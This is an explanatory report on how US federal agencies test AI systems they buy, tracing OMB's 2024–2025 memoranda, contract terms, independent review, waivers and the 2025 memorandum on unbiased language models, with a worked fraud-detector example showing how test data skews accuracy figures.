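# External testing of AI systems by and for the US government, and how testing requirements enter federal guidance and contracts

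## What external testing is and how it becomes a federal requirement

External testing of an AI system is testing by anyone other than its developer, such as the agency that buys it, a government laboratory or a private firm. In the United States, the question of who should test these systems arises largely when federal agencies buy them. Agencies use AI for tasks as varied as spotting invasive bullfrogs and estimating veterans' risk of suicide, according to agency inventories cited in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025). A vendor usually knows what data went into its system and where the system failed in trials, while the buyer relies on the vendor's documents and whatever it can learn by trying the product.

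Testing rules reach vendors in three stages. Congress instructs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out the President's policies on how the government runs internally. OMB then instructs the agencies, and the agencies write contracts. A vendor has no duty until the contract stage, and that duty can shrink at each earlier stage.

### Who does the testing

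Developers test their own systems first, with full access to the model and full control over which results they publish. A buying agency has less access but knows the cases it will use the system for. If the agency cannot see the code, the model or the data, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) directs it to test another way, such as by sending queries to the service and observing the outputs, or by giving test data to the vendor, which runs the test and returns the results.

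A government laboratory, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, can put many vendors' products through the same test and has no financial stake in which products sell, but it does not know a particular agency's caseload. A private third party can be hired for either kind of work, though much depends on whether the vendor or the agency pays. Purchasing rules allowed the use of outside laboratories long before AI. In 2002, the Code of Federal Regulations let a contractor run required tests in its own laboratory or in any other that the government found acceptable.

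"Independent" is a looser term than "external". OMB requires an independent reviewer for the most consequential systems, but that reviewer works inside the agency and need only have stayed out of the system's development. OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also lets a vendor's own staff carry out the testing for an independent evaluation, provided that the agency monitors the testing closely and gets results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

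### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation measures what a system does, for instance how many fraudulent claims it catches. An audit checks whether a system or a company meets a stated standard, or whether a claim about it is true. A system can pass an audit and still work badly if the standard doesn't cover what went wrong. An evaluation may produce careful measurements without a pass mark to compare them to.

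When OMB was drafting its first AI memorandum, commenters asked it to fold the new AI requirements into FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services on security grounds. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's reply to the public comments, described FedRAMP as a standard process whose output agencies use to validate a vendor's security claims. The AI guidance, by contrast, dealt with the particular way an agency uses AI and the consequences for the people affected. OMB noted that testing a text summariser in realistic conditions would differ considerably from one use to another.

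Many commenters wanted a "do once, use many" arrangement, in which any agency would accept a form the vendor had completed for another. This suits an audit against a common standard but not an evaluation of how a system performs on one agency's cases, because the next agency has different cases.

### Why the choice of test data matters

Suppose an agency buys a fraud detector for benefit claims. The detector catches 95% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The vendor tested the product on a set of claims, half of them fraudulent, which is scaled here to 100,000 for comparison.

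| | Agency's claims | Vendor's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Honest claims | 99,000 | 50,000 |
| Frauds flagged (95%) | 950 | 47,500 |
| Honest claims flagged (5%) | 4,950 | 2,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 16% | 95% |
| Share of all claims sorted correctly | 95% | 95% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but the number of honest claims it could wrongly flag differs. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *c* the share of frauds caught and *w* the share of honest claims wrongly flagged, then the share of flags that are right is *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*)). With *p* at one half, the result is 95%. With *p* at one hundredth, about five flags in six are wrong. For even half the flags on the agency's claims to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of the honest ones.

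The vendor may have tested in good faith, since a set rich in fraud is a sensible way to measure the catch rate. Collecting 500 known frauds takes about 1,000 claims from a half-fraud set but about 50,000 from the agency's own stream, and somebody has to establish the truth about each claim. The product is 95% accurate in both settings, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the agency's claims.

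An analyst who knows the local fraud rate can correct for it with the formula, but only a test on claims like the agency's own would show that the detector's 5% rate of wrong flags has changed. If honest claimants in the agency's region file more unusual paperwork and the detector wrongly flags 8% of them, the number of honest people flagged rises to 7,920 and the share of flags that are correct falls to about 11%. Vendors can also tune a product to a test they have already seen, which makes the score meaningless. For both reasons, OMB requires independent evaluations to use data the agency has defined, and adds that the data should be out of the vendor's reach and as close as possible to what the system will handle in use.

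### The arguments over requiring it

The simplest argument for external testing is that a vendor chooses the test set, the measure and the results it advertises while trying to win a sale, but the agency and the public bear the consequences of later errors. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) gives the example of Medicare's WISeR model, a plan to try out AI and other tools in deciding whether to approve treatments in advance. If such a tool wrongly marks a treatment as suspicious, a patient may wait for care or go without it. A second argument is that local conditions differ, and even a scrupulous vendor cannot test on local cases it has never had.

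The arguments against a broad testing requirement are cost and delay. Someone must assemble and label the data, build a safe test environment, and give the testers time with the product. A large company can spread that expense over many contracts, but a small one may have only one. The FAR Council, which writes the government's shared purchasing rules, has pointed out that most opportunities for small businesses are in commercial products and services, so extra tests there would fall heavily on them. The cost grows if each agency repeats the work. A vendor may also replace the tested version before the report is ready.

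These objections apply more to some tests than to others. In the fraud example, an agency that only wants to know how often the flags are right does not need 50,000 labelled claims. It can investigate a random 400 of the flagged claims and estimate the share that are fraudulent to within about four percentage points. That would be enough to reveal the gap between 16% and 95%, though it would not find the frauds the detector missed. Cost is therefore a good reason to match the test to the use, but a weaker reason to rely on the vendor's figure when a wrong flag can delay someone's benefits. OMB takes roughly this approach. It reserves its strictest practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is high-impact.

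### From statute to executive order

The process begins with two statutes, both reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes*. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the director of OMB to send every agency head a memorandum on AI and to update it at least every two years for ten years. Each agency must then publish either a plan to achieve consistency with the memorandum or a statement that it neither uses AI nor expects to. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires OMB to develop a way to ensure that contracts for AI systems align with that guidance. The contract provision expires on 23 December 2027, five years after enactment.

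These duties apply to OMB and the agencies, not to vendors. OMB's first memorandum was due in September 2021, within 270 days of the 2020 Act, but it came out in March 2024. The section that created the deadline sets no penalty for missing it.

Presidents add direction by executive order, which binds the executive branch but not the companies that sell to its agencies, and which stays in force until a president revokes it. President Biden's 2023 order directed OMB to set minimum practices for managing the risks of government AI. President Trump rescinded that order and, in Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, directed OMB to revise the resulting memorandum, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

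### What OMB can and cannot order

An OMB memorandum turns these instructions into tasks. Friedler and Selbst call such documents "intermediate instruments", which are specific enough for an agency to follow and for OMB to check, but general enough to cover AI systems for subjects as different as bullfrogs and suicide risk. The memoranda bind agencies. Under OMB's general AI memoranda of 2024 and 2025, an agency must stop using a high-impact system that falls short of the required practices. This sanction affects the vendor only because a customer stops using its product.

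OMB published a draft of the first memorandum in November 2023, and one commenter doubted that the office had the power to order agencies to stop. The advisory wording of the 2020 Act gives this doubt some support, since Congress asked for a memorandum that would "inform" policies, "recommend" approaches and "identify" best practices. But OMB also cited the 2022 statute, which lets the director address "any other issue or concern" relevant to appropriate use, and its own older authority to set binding policy on how agencies manage information technology. Together these make a stronger case than the 2020 Act alone, and the duty to publish a plan for consistency makes little sense if agencies may treat the memorandum as optional. OMB still prepared for a legal challenge by stating in the 2025 version that if a court blocks one provision, the others should stand.

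Other commenters wanted OMB to enforce compliance by making agencies' budgets depend on it. OMB answered that it had several ways to oversee agencies and did not think it necessary or appropriate to commit to that one in advance.

The memoranda also do not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence work, military command and weapons. Commenters feared that an agency could use a slight security purpose to shield a law enforcement or immigration tool. OMB replied that the President's order did not allow it to include national security systems, and that the law limits which systems qualify. OMB also excludes common commercial products with AI built in. This exception depends on whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that corrects spelling is exempt, though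 probably not if the agency buys it mainly for its AI functions. The purchasing memorandum also exempts AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative while doing other work.

### From agency policy to the contract

Each agency then writes its own procedures, which bind its staff. Langevin compared several of these plans and found them uneven. The Department of Homeland Security asks for a written risk assessment before its chief AI officer grants a waiver, a documented exemption from one of OMB's required practices. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small criminal justice agency, was still developing its process. Langevin also cites 2023 research in which fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI authorities could be verified as done. At this stage, a testing rule can lapse without being repealed because an agency has nobody to carry it out.

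Purchasing officials work from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for government contracts. Policy enters the FAR through formal rulemaking or, more quickly, through a class deviation, which is an agency's authorised departure from the regulation. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* is an example, though it covers commercial buying in general. President Trump ordered a simpler FAR, OMB issued guidance in May 2025, and Defense Department contracting officers had to use the rewritten text from 1 February 2026. By late September 2026 the FAR Council had proposed eight of the overhaul's twelve formal rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), and virtually all agencies were working under deviations.

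The President's policy for the overhaul is to keep only provisions that a statute requires or that are essential to sound procurement. Congress has told OMB to align AI contracts with its own guidance but has not required external testing, so supporters of a testing rule would probably have to show that it is essential. If adopted, the rule would also face review at least every four years under a process that OMB (2026) described when it announced the proposed rules.

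The older obstacle is the preference for buying commercial products on commercial terms. For several kinds of service, including most knowledge-based ones, a Defense Department contracting officer may not sign a larger non-commercial contract until an official determines in writing that no commercial service can meet the need. Under the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contract quality assurance* (2026), the government relies on a commercial supplier's existing quality checks instead of its own testing before delivery, unless inspection during production is customary in that market. For commercial services, it relies on the contractor for all testing before delivery.

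Agencies may still try out competing products before choosing one, and they may monitor a system once it is running. But they can't easily demand more testing from a commercial vendor before delivery than its other customers do. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Special Requirements for the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2016) required contracting officers to request a waiver for government testing beyond customary practice, but counted a practice as customary if the industry used it at least sometimes. Under that definition, agencies would find it easier to require outside tests of AI if private buyers began to insist on them.

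Testing requirements bind a vendor through its contract. Under an older text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance*, no contract may prevent the government from inspecting, and agencies generally reject goods or services that do not conform, so the vendor can lose the sale and the payment. For AI, OMB tells agencies to include a right to regular monitoring in contracts and to require vendors to provide the access and time that an independent evaluation needs. Those terms apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them after that date.

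The vendor then has to provide evidence. This may be test results, a description of its methods, or a model card (a developer's own account of a model and its limits), or the vendor may give the agency's testers access to the system. The vendor can be held legally liable for false statements about any of this, but it only has to meet the terms of the clause. If the fraud detector's contract requires "95% accuracy", the product complies on both the vendor's test set and the agency's claims, even though it flags 4,950 honest people. The same product would fail if the contract required at least half of its flags to be correct on the agency's claims.

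## OMB's general AI memoranda of 2024 and 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later. Biden made the minimum practices described in the previous section compulsory, but in section 10.1(b)(viii) he asked OMB only for recommendations. One subject of these recommendations was "external testing for AI, including AI red-teaming for generative AI", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave, and generative AI produces text, images or other content. Another subject was the independent evaluation of vendors' claims about their products.

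OMB responded with two memoranda. In March 2024 it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB 2024), known as M-24-10, on how agencies use AI. Six months later OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young 2024), on how agencies buy AI. In it, she told agencies which testing rights to write into contracts. On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and M-24-18 with M-25-22.

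### What became of the two instructions

In M-24-10, OMB "encouraged" agencies buying generative AI to require the results of "internal or external testing", including red-teaming, so a vendor could comply with its own tests. M-24-18 made red-teaming terms compulsory for generative AI bought for general use across an agency, according to HackerOne's *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming*. HackerOne sells such testing and had lobbied for the change. The minimum practices in M-25-21 and the contract terms in M-25-22 do not include red-teaming. OMB promised separate "playbooks" for particular kinds of AI, including generative AI, and later in 2025 it issued M-26-04, a memorandum on unbiased language models.

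M-24-10 dropped the word "independent" from the instruction on evaluating vendors' claims. Under that memo, agencies "should" regularly evaluate what contractors claim about effectiveness and risk controls, partly by testing the product in the setting where they expect to use it. In M-25-21, OMB only "encouraged" agencies to test and validate vendors' products, "where practicable".

OMB had a legal reason for the mild wording of M-24-10. In its reply to public comments, OMB explained that the memorandum did not require specific contract terms, consistent with the statutes behind it, and that a separate document on purchasing would follow. Much of the testing language in that document, M-24-18, was mandatory.

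M-25-22 does, however, add a testing requirement that Young's contract rules for high-stakes AI lacked. When agencies compare proposals, they "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions". Testing at this stage is useful because the vendors are still competing and have a reason to cooperate. But the test is likely to be short, and the agency may not yet have decided exactly how it will use the product.

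### Testing before and after a system goes into use

The strictest rules of 2024 applied to "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. In 2025 OMB merged these into one category, "high-impact" AI. Friedler and Selbst found that the rules still covered largely the same systems, although OMB no longer presumes that election systems and a long list of educational uses are covered.

For these systems, M-24-10 said that agencies "must conduct adequate testing" to ensure that the AI would work in its intended real-world context. Its language on test conditions and results was weaker. Conditions "should" mirror actual use as closely as possible, and results "should" show that the system would deliver its expected benefits with its risks under control, "or else the agency should not use the AI".

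M-25-21 requires agencies to "develop pre-deployment testing" and prepare risk-reduction plans that reflect "expected real-world outcomes". The heading above this requirement uses the word "conduct", which suggests that agencies must run the tests, although "develop" alone could mean only planning them. More significantly, OMB dropped its earlier instructions to test systems under conditions like those of actual use and not to use systems whose results fall short. It kept a broader rule that agencies must stop using high-impact AI if proper risk mitigation is impossible.

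Neither memorandum sets a passing score, so the agency decides whether a system's results are good enough. For example, about 16% of the flags from the fraud detector in the previous section are correct on the agency's claims. Under M-25-21, the agency must record the detector's expected benefit, using specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and compare it with the agency's existing process. The detector is an improvement if staff working by hand are right about one suspicious claim in ten, but it is worse if they are right about one in three.

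Systems also change after purchase. M-24-10 required a human review at least once a year and after any significant modification, and each review had to include renewed testing in real-world conditions. M-25-21 requires testing and periodic review "where feasible". Each agency sets its own timetable in the impact assessment, which describes the system's purpose, data and likely effects. The assessment must also say what happens after a significant modification. This approach may save unnecessary work on stable systems that few people depend on, but it leaves agencies to decide how long test results remain valid for products that vendors update often.

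A third testing duty applied only to rights-impacting AI. Under M-24-10, agencies had to check in a real-world context whether a model performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. Suppose four-fifths of the honest claims in the fraud example come from one group, and the detector wrongly flags 4% of them. The rest come from another group, and it wrongly flags 9% of those. The overall rate is still 5%, or 4,950 honest claims, so only a test by group would show that honest people in the smaller group are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

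M-25-21 does not explicitly require that comparison. Agencies must look for adverse impacts, including possible violations of civil rights law, and make "appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst were careful not to assume a motive for every cut, since the new memorandum is about 9,700 words long and the old one about 14,700. But they judged this change to be probably deliberate, partly because the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear at all. Friedler was not a neutral reader, having contributed to the 2024 memorandum while working at the White House, but the deletions are easy to check.

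### What "independent" means

M-24-10 instructed agencies to "independently evaluate the AI". The reviewer read the impact assessment and the results of the agency's own testing, without running a second test, and judged whether the system worked as intended and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The chief AI officer, an oversight board or an existing testing office within the agency could do the review. OMB excluded only reviewers who had been "directly involved in the system's development".

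That rule excludes almost nobody when an agency buys a product from a vendor. The vendor's engineers built the fraud detector, so everyone at the agency is independent of its development, including the manager who chose it and the team that hopes to clear its backlog with it. M-24-10 required the yearly review to be overseen by someone with no direct part in the system's development or operation, a stricter rule that has no equivalent in M-25-21.

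M-25-21 requires the independent reviewer to be someone "within the agency who has not been involved in the development". A private laboratory could supply evidence, but on a plain reading someone at the agency would still have to carry out the review.

The reviewer's task also narrowed in 2025 to identifying "potential concerns or gaps" in the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who formally accepts the risk. OMB wants that official to be at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for what the system is supposed to achieve. The official who can accept the risk despite the reviewer's objections may therefore be the person who most wants the system to succeed.

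An internal reviewer knows the caseload, can often see records that an outside firm could not easily obtain, and costs little. A written objection also leaves a record that an inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, can find later. But the reviewer works for the organisation that wants the system, and neither memorandum protects a reviewer who objects.

The purchasing memoranda use "independent" differently, with "independent evaluation" meaning a test on data the agency has defined. The vendor may still run the test itself.

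### The terms a vendor has to accept

The 2024 purchasing memorandum's terms below applied to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, while the testing terms in its 2025 counterpart, M-25-22, apply to AI contracts more generally.

| Subject | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Agencies "must" use data they define; the vendor "should not" have access, "to the extent practicable" | Agencies "must" use data they define; the vendor "should not" have access |
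| Access for testers | Contracts "must" give access and time to the agency and to others testing on its behalf | Vendors "must" give access and time to the agency |
| Testing by the vendor | Allowed, if detailed enough to verify or reproduce where practicable | Allowed on the same condition, but the agency "must closely monitor" it |
| Disclosure | Contracts "must not" stop agencies disclosing their test methods and results | Contracts "must not" stop agencies "internally disclosing" the vendor's methods or the results |
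| Results by demographic group | Contracts "must" require them, where appropriate | No such term |
| Vendor information | Agencies "must consider" eight categories and put whatever they need for compliance into the contract | Agencies "should" require enough description to complete an impact assessment |
| Serious incidents | Contracts "must", as far as practicable, require prompt reports, normally within 72 hours | No such term |

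The change in the second row matters most for external testing. M-24-18 required the contract to oblige the vendor to give access to a private laboratory hired by the agency. Under M-25-22, an agency can still hire a private laboratory, but it has to negotiate that access itself, and a vendor worried about its trade secrets can refuse. The 2024 terms on demographic results also left room for outside testing, because a vendor could supply an equally detailed third-party evaluation in place of its own test.

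The word "internally" could also raise costs. If it means "within one agency", a vendor may be able to stop that agency from sharing its results with the next buyer, which would then have to repeat the work. OMB may have meant "within the government", since M-25-21 tells agencies to reuse one another's "assessments of AI performance" to avoid duplicate spending. On either reading, a contract can keep the results from the public.

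M-25-22 is slightly firmer on test data than its predecessor because it omits "to the extent practicable". But both memoranda on use make an exception that lets an agency that cannot see the model give its evaluation data to the vendor and receive the results. Because the vendor has then seen the data, the agency needs a new set for its next test or has to check that the vendor has not trained the product on the old one. M-24-10 said that agencies "should" make sure of this "as appropriate", and M-25-21 says they are "encouraged" to do so where practicable.

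Information from the vendor can reveal the same problem. One of Young's eight categories was the source and quality of the vendor's test data, including how much it overlapped with the training data. The others included performance for particular groups, the origin of the training data, the models inside the product and their known limitations.

Vendors had objected to disclosing information about training data when OMB circulated its draft in 2023. Commenters argued that nobody could exhaustively document training sets of hundreds of gigabytes, and that trying might reveal trade secrets. Some wanted the rules to cover only data that the agency added. OMB agreed to accept summaries, using the phrase "sufficient descriptive information", but refused to exempt vendors' data because flaws in training data affect how a system performs later. M-25-22 keeps the phrase but drops the list of categories,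 so contracting officers must decide what is sufficient.

M-24-18 also applied to contracts that agencies had already signed. Agencies had to identify existing contracts involving rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI by 1 November 2024 and bring them into compliance by 1 December. For other AI contracts, the rules took effect on 23 March 2025, 180 days after OMB issued the memorandum, and OMB rescinded it eleven days later. M-25-22 applies to existing contracts only when an agency renews or extends them. M-25-21 can therefore require an agency to test a system even if an older contract gives the agency no right to the vendor's help.

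### Waivers, extensions and pilots

An agency that cannot carry out one of the minimum practices can ask its chief AI officer for a waiver. Both memoranda require the officer to find, after a written risk assessment of the particular system, that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons, as far as the law allows.

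Commenters on the 2023 draft thought chief AI officers had too much discretion, and they proposed publishing waivers, reviewing them regularly, limiting their duration or abolishing them. In response, OMB added the annual certification and the public summary. It did not add a time limit, so an officer can certify the same waiver year after year.

M-24-10 also let OMB grant a nonrenewable extension of up to one year for a use of AI that could not feasibly comply by the deadline. M-25-21 has no such procedure, but it gave every agency another year to comply.

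M-25-21 adds an exemption for pilots. In 2024 OMB encouraged agencies to use pilots for the final stages of testing, but its exemption for AI under test covered controlled conditions and generally excluded real-world use. Under M-25-21, a pilot involving real people is exempt from the minimum practices if it is "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should let people opt in and out when possible, and apply the practices where practicable. The exemption makes some sense because an agency often cannot learn how a system will perform without trying it, but OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. If the 100,000 claims in the fraud detector example represent a year's work, a six-month trial on a tenth of the claims would wrongly flag nearly 250 honest ones.

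### The case for agency discretion

The Trump administration argued mainly for speed. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, which handles technology policy within OMB, blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Lynne Parker of the White House science office said the new memoranda would make agencies more efficient and support a competitive American market, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. M-25-21 directs agencies to match their risk management to the risk of each use and to delegate decisions so that "swift action is possible".

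This argument fits some of the changes better than others. An agency saves time if it no longer has to repeat a real-world test every year on a system that hasn't changed, but losing a contractual right to bring in an outside tester saves it very little, since it never had to use that right. Removing the term may have made negotiations with vendors easier, but neither Barbaccia nor Parker said so in those remarks.

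There is also a practical argument for agency discretion, which applies equally to the 2024 memoranda and their replacements. Friedler and Selbst point out that agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, far too many for OMB's one technical office to supervise. Health officials are better placed than OMB to judge a medical system. OMB can check whether an assessment exists and who signed it, but it often lacks the expertise to judge the quality of the test, so its rules concentrate on procedure.

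Canada's approach is more centralized. Its agencies answer a standard questionnaire that produces a risk score, and higher scores bring stricter requirements, including peer review. The riskiest systems need approval from the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB. Agencies also publish the completed questionnaires. Friedler and Selbst note one drawback, which is that a good answer to one question can offset a serious risk in another, whereas OMB requires all of its minimum practices.

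Critics of discretion expect two agencies with similar systems to do quite different amounts of testing. Langevin's comparison of agency plans, described in the previous section, found similar unevenness in their waiver procedures. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls M-25-21 a "more flexible, agency-driven model". It had earlier found that agencies and vendors struggled to tell when in a purchase to assess risk. Friedler and Selbst worry more about evasion, arguing that a requirement as vague as "appropriate mitigations" lets officials claim success after doing very little.

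These criticisms are strongest where OMB removed a fixed minimum, as it did with annual retesting and comparisons between demographic groups. A well-staffed agency may continue both, but an agency with one overworked AI specialist has less reason to, and nothing in M-25-21 would let the people affected by its system see whether it had stopped.

### The April 2026 deadline

OMB moved agencies' compliance deadline twice. Its 2023 draft proposed 1 August 2024, but many commenters called that too aggressive, so the final M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024. M-25-21 then gave them 365 days from its release, until 3 April 2026. Systems that had to meet the original practices or stop operating by December 2024 therefore had sixteen more months to meet the revised ones.

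By the new date, agencies had to "document implementation" of the minimum practices for each high-impact use, "be prepared to report them" to OMB, and stop using any system that did not comply. An agency could meet this deadline without publishing any test results, because the documents stay in its files unless OMB asks for them or includes them in the annual inventory.

The public record consists mainly of those inventories and the summaries of waivers. The inventories leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Inventories under M-24-10 described each system's risks and the steps taken to reduce them, but earlier ones did not. When Friedler and Selbst wrote in 2025, it was unclear which format OMB would follow. The number of waivers is a poor measure of how much testing agencies do, because an agency with no waivers may have tested everything or may have decided that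 few of its systems were high-impact.

### Hiring, and how classification decides whether a test is due

Deciding that a system is not high-impact became much easier in 2025. Under M-24-10, if a use appeared on OMB's list of presumed cases, only the agency's chief AI officer could remove it from the strict category. The officer had to document a risk assessment and report to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" explains in writing to the chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition, and OMB sees the explanation if it asks. The agency must still publish a summary, and the chief AI officer can reverse the decision. But a waiver now takes far more work than a reclassification, so an official who finds a test burdensome has a reason to try reclassification first.

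OMB also changed the wording of the presumption. The 2024 version covered AI used to "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, including pre-employment screening and hiring. The 2025 version covers AI that serves as "a principal basis" for a decision. A tool that is one of several influences on a decision could meet the 2024 wording but not the 2025 wording.

The 2025 definition of high-impact AI expressly includes effects on a person's access to employment. In August 2026, however, the Office of Personnel Management issued a memo that treats many uses of AI in hiring as not high-impact.

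Suppose an agency receives 2,000 applications for a job and uses a tool to rank them. If the recruiter reads only the top 100, the ranking is the principal basis for rejecting the other 1,900, which nobody reads. If the recruiter reads all 2,000 and uses the ranking only to decide where to start, the agency has a better argument that the ranking is not the principal basis for its decision. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the recruiter's involvement alone does not determine whether the tool is high-impact.

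The tool and its errors may be the same in both cases. If the agency classifies the tool as high-impact, it must test it before deployment, complete an impact assessment with an independent review, and continue monitoring it. If not, none of these requirements apply and the agency needs no waiver. Under M-25-22, an agency buying the tool should still try it before awarding the contract, as far as practicable. But OMB's minimum practices would not then require the agency to find out whether the ranking works on its own applicants before rejecting 1,900 of them.

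## OMB's 2025 memorandum on unbiased language models

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on the purchase of large language models (LLMs), which are generative AI models that write text in answer to users' requests. The order tells agency heads to buy only LLMs developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An ideologically neutral model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

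In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump gave examples of AI output he objected to. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another model's response was that a user should not "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately, but is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

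Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question), its specifications or its evaluations. The word "intentionally" makes compliance depend partly on the developer's intent, which no test of a model's answers can settle.

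Trump gave OMB 120 days to write guidance, and OMB took three weeks longer. On 11 December 2025 its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It restates both principles for agencies but leaves out the words "such as DEI". The memorandum covers every LLM an agency buys, not just those for high-impact uses. It keeps OMB's earlier exemptions for national security systems and contractors' incidental use of AI, and adds one for models under a free open-source licence.

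### What vendors have to disclose

Agencies must obtain enough information from the vendor to determine whether a model complies with the principles. OMB set two levels of disclosure.

| Level | Item | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum: agencies must request it | Acceptable use policy | Uses the developer considers appropriate and inappropriate |
| | Model, system or data card | Usually a summary of training, known risks and benchmark scores |
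| | Resources for users | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help |
| | Feedback mechanism | An inbox or contact for reporting answers that violate the principles |
| Enhanced: agencies may request it | Training and operation | Steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters, red-teaming for bias, work done abroad, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators |
| | Evaluations | Methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, and benchmark scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions |
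| | Controls for the customer | Tools for adding instructions, comparing answers or models, and showing sources |
| | Changes by a reseller | Filters, prompts or extra training added to another company's model |

Bias tests appear only at the enhanced level. An agency can therefore follow the memorandum without asking whether anyone has tested the model for bias, although a model card may include such a test. OMB suggests that agencies may want more documentation for models that serve the public. It also accepts that resellers, through whom agencies often buy, may know little about how the developer built the model.

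OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model turns an input into an answer. It does not ban such requirements. Without the weights, a tester can still check for neutrality by comparing a model's answers, but may find it harder to learn why the model leans one way.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), noted that M-26-04 bars no particular model and that many developers already publish some of this information. But OMB wants the required contract terms to be "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The firm warned that vendors could also face liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false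 claims for government money. Under Trump's order, a vendor must also pay the cost of removing its model if the agency ends the contract for noncompliance after giving it time to fix the problem. M-26-04 does not mention this charge.

The requirements apply to any solicitation or order for an LLM after 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, including a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. For existing contracts, OMB says only that agencies "should, to the extent practicable" add the terms before using an option to extend the contract. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

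The weak rule for existing contracts covers a large part of the market, because most of the leading developers already had federal contracts when the memorandum came out. For example, Elon Musk's xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for $0.42 per agency. If nobody amends that contract, it can run without the new terms for about 15 of the memorandum's 24 months.

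### Vendors evaluating themselves

M-26-04 requires disclosure, but neither of its two disclosure levels calls for a test by anyone other than the vendor. OMB also did not add a neutrality test to the trial that M-25-22 already directs agencies to run before awarding a contract.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Merve Hickok (2026) argued that the government "cannot outsource its testing and evaluation to the very parties who benefit". She wrote that companies can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and that OMB set no minimum level of detail for the documents. She gave the example of xAI, whose model card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias but did not meaningfully explain how the company had reduced it, and whose card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Hickok campaigns on this question, and her organisation, the Center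 for AI and Digital Policy, had pressed OMB to require independent evaluation of vendors' claims. It also belonged to a coalition that told OMB that buying Grok violated the executive order.

Hickok also objected that complaints usually go to the vendor, which then decides whether to act. Agencies may receive some complaints through their own reporting procedures, but complaints are a poor way to detect political bias because, unlike a false date, it is hard to recognise in a single answer. Someone who asks for the case for a tax cut, for example, doesn't see how well the same model would have argued against it.

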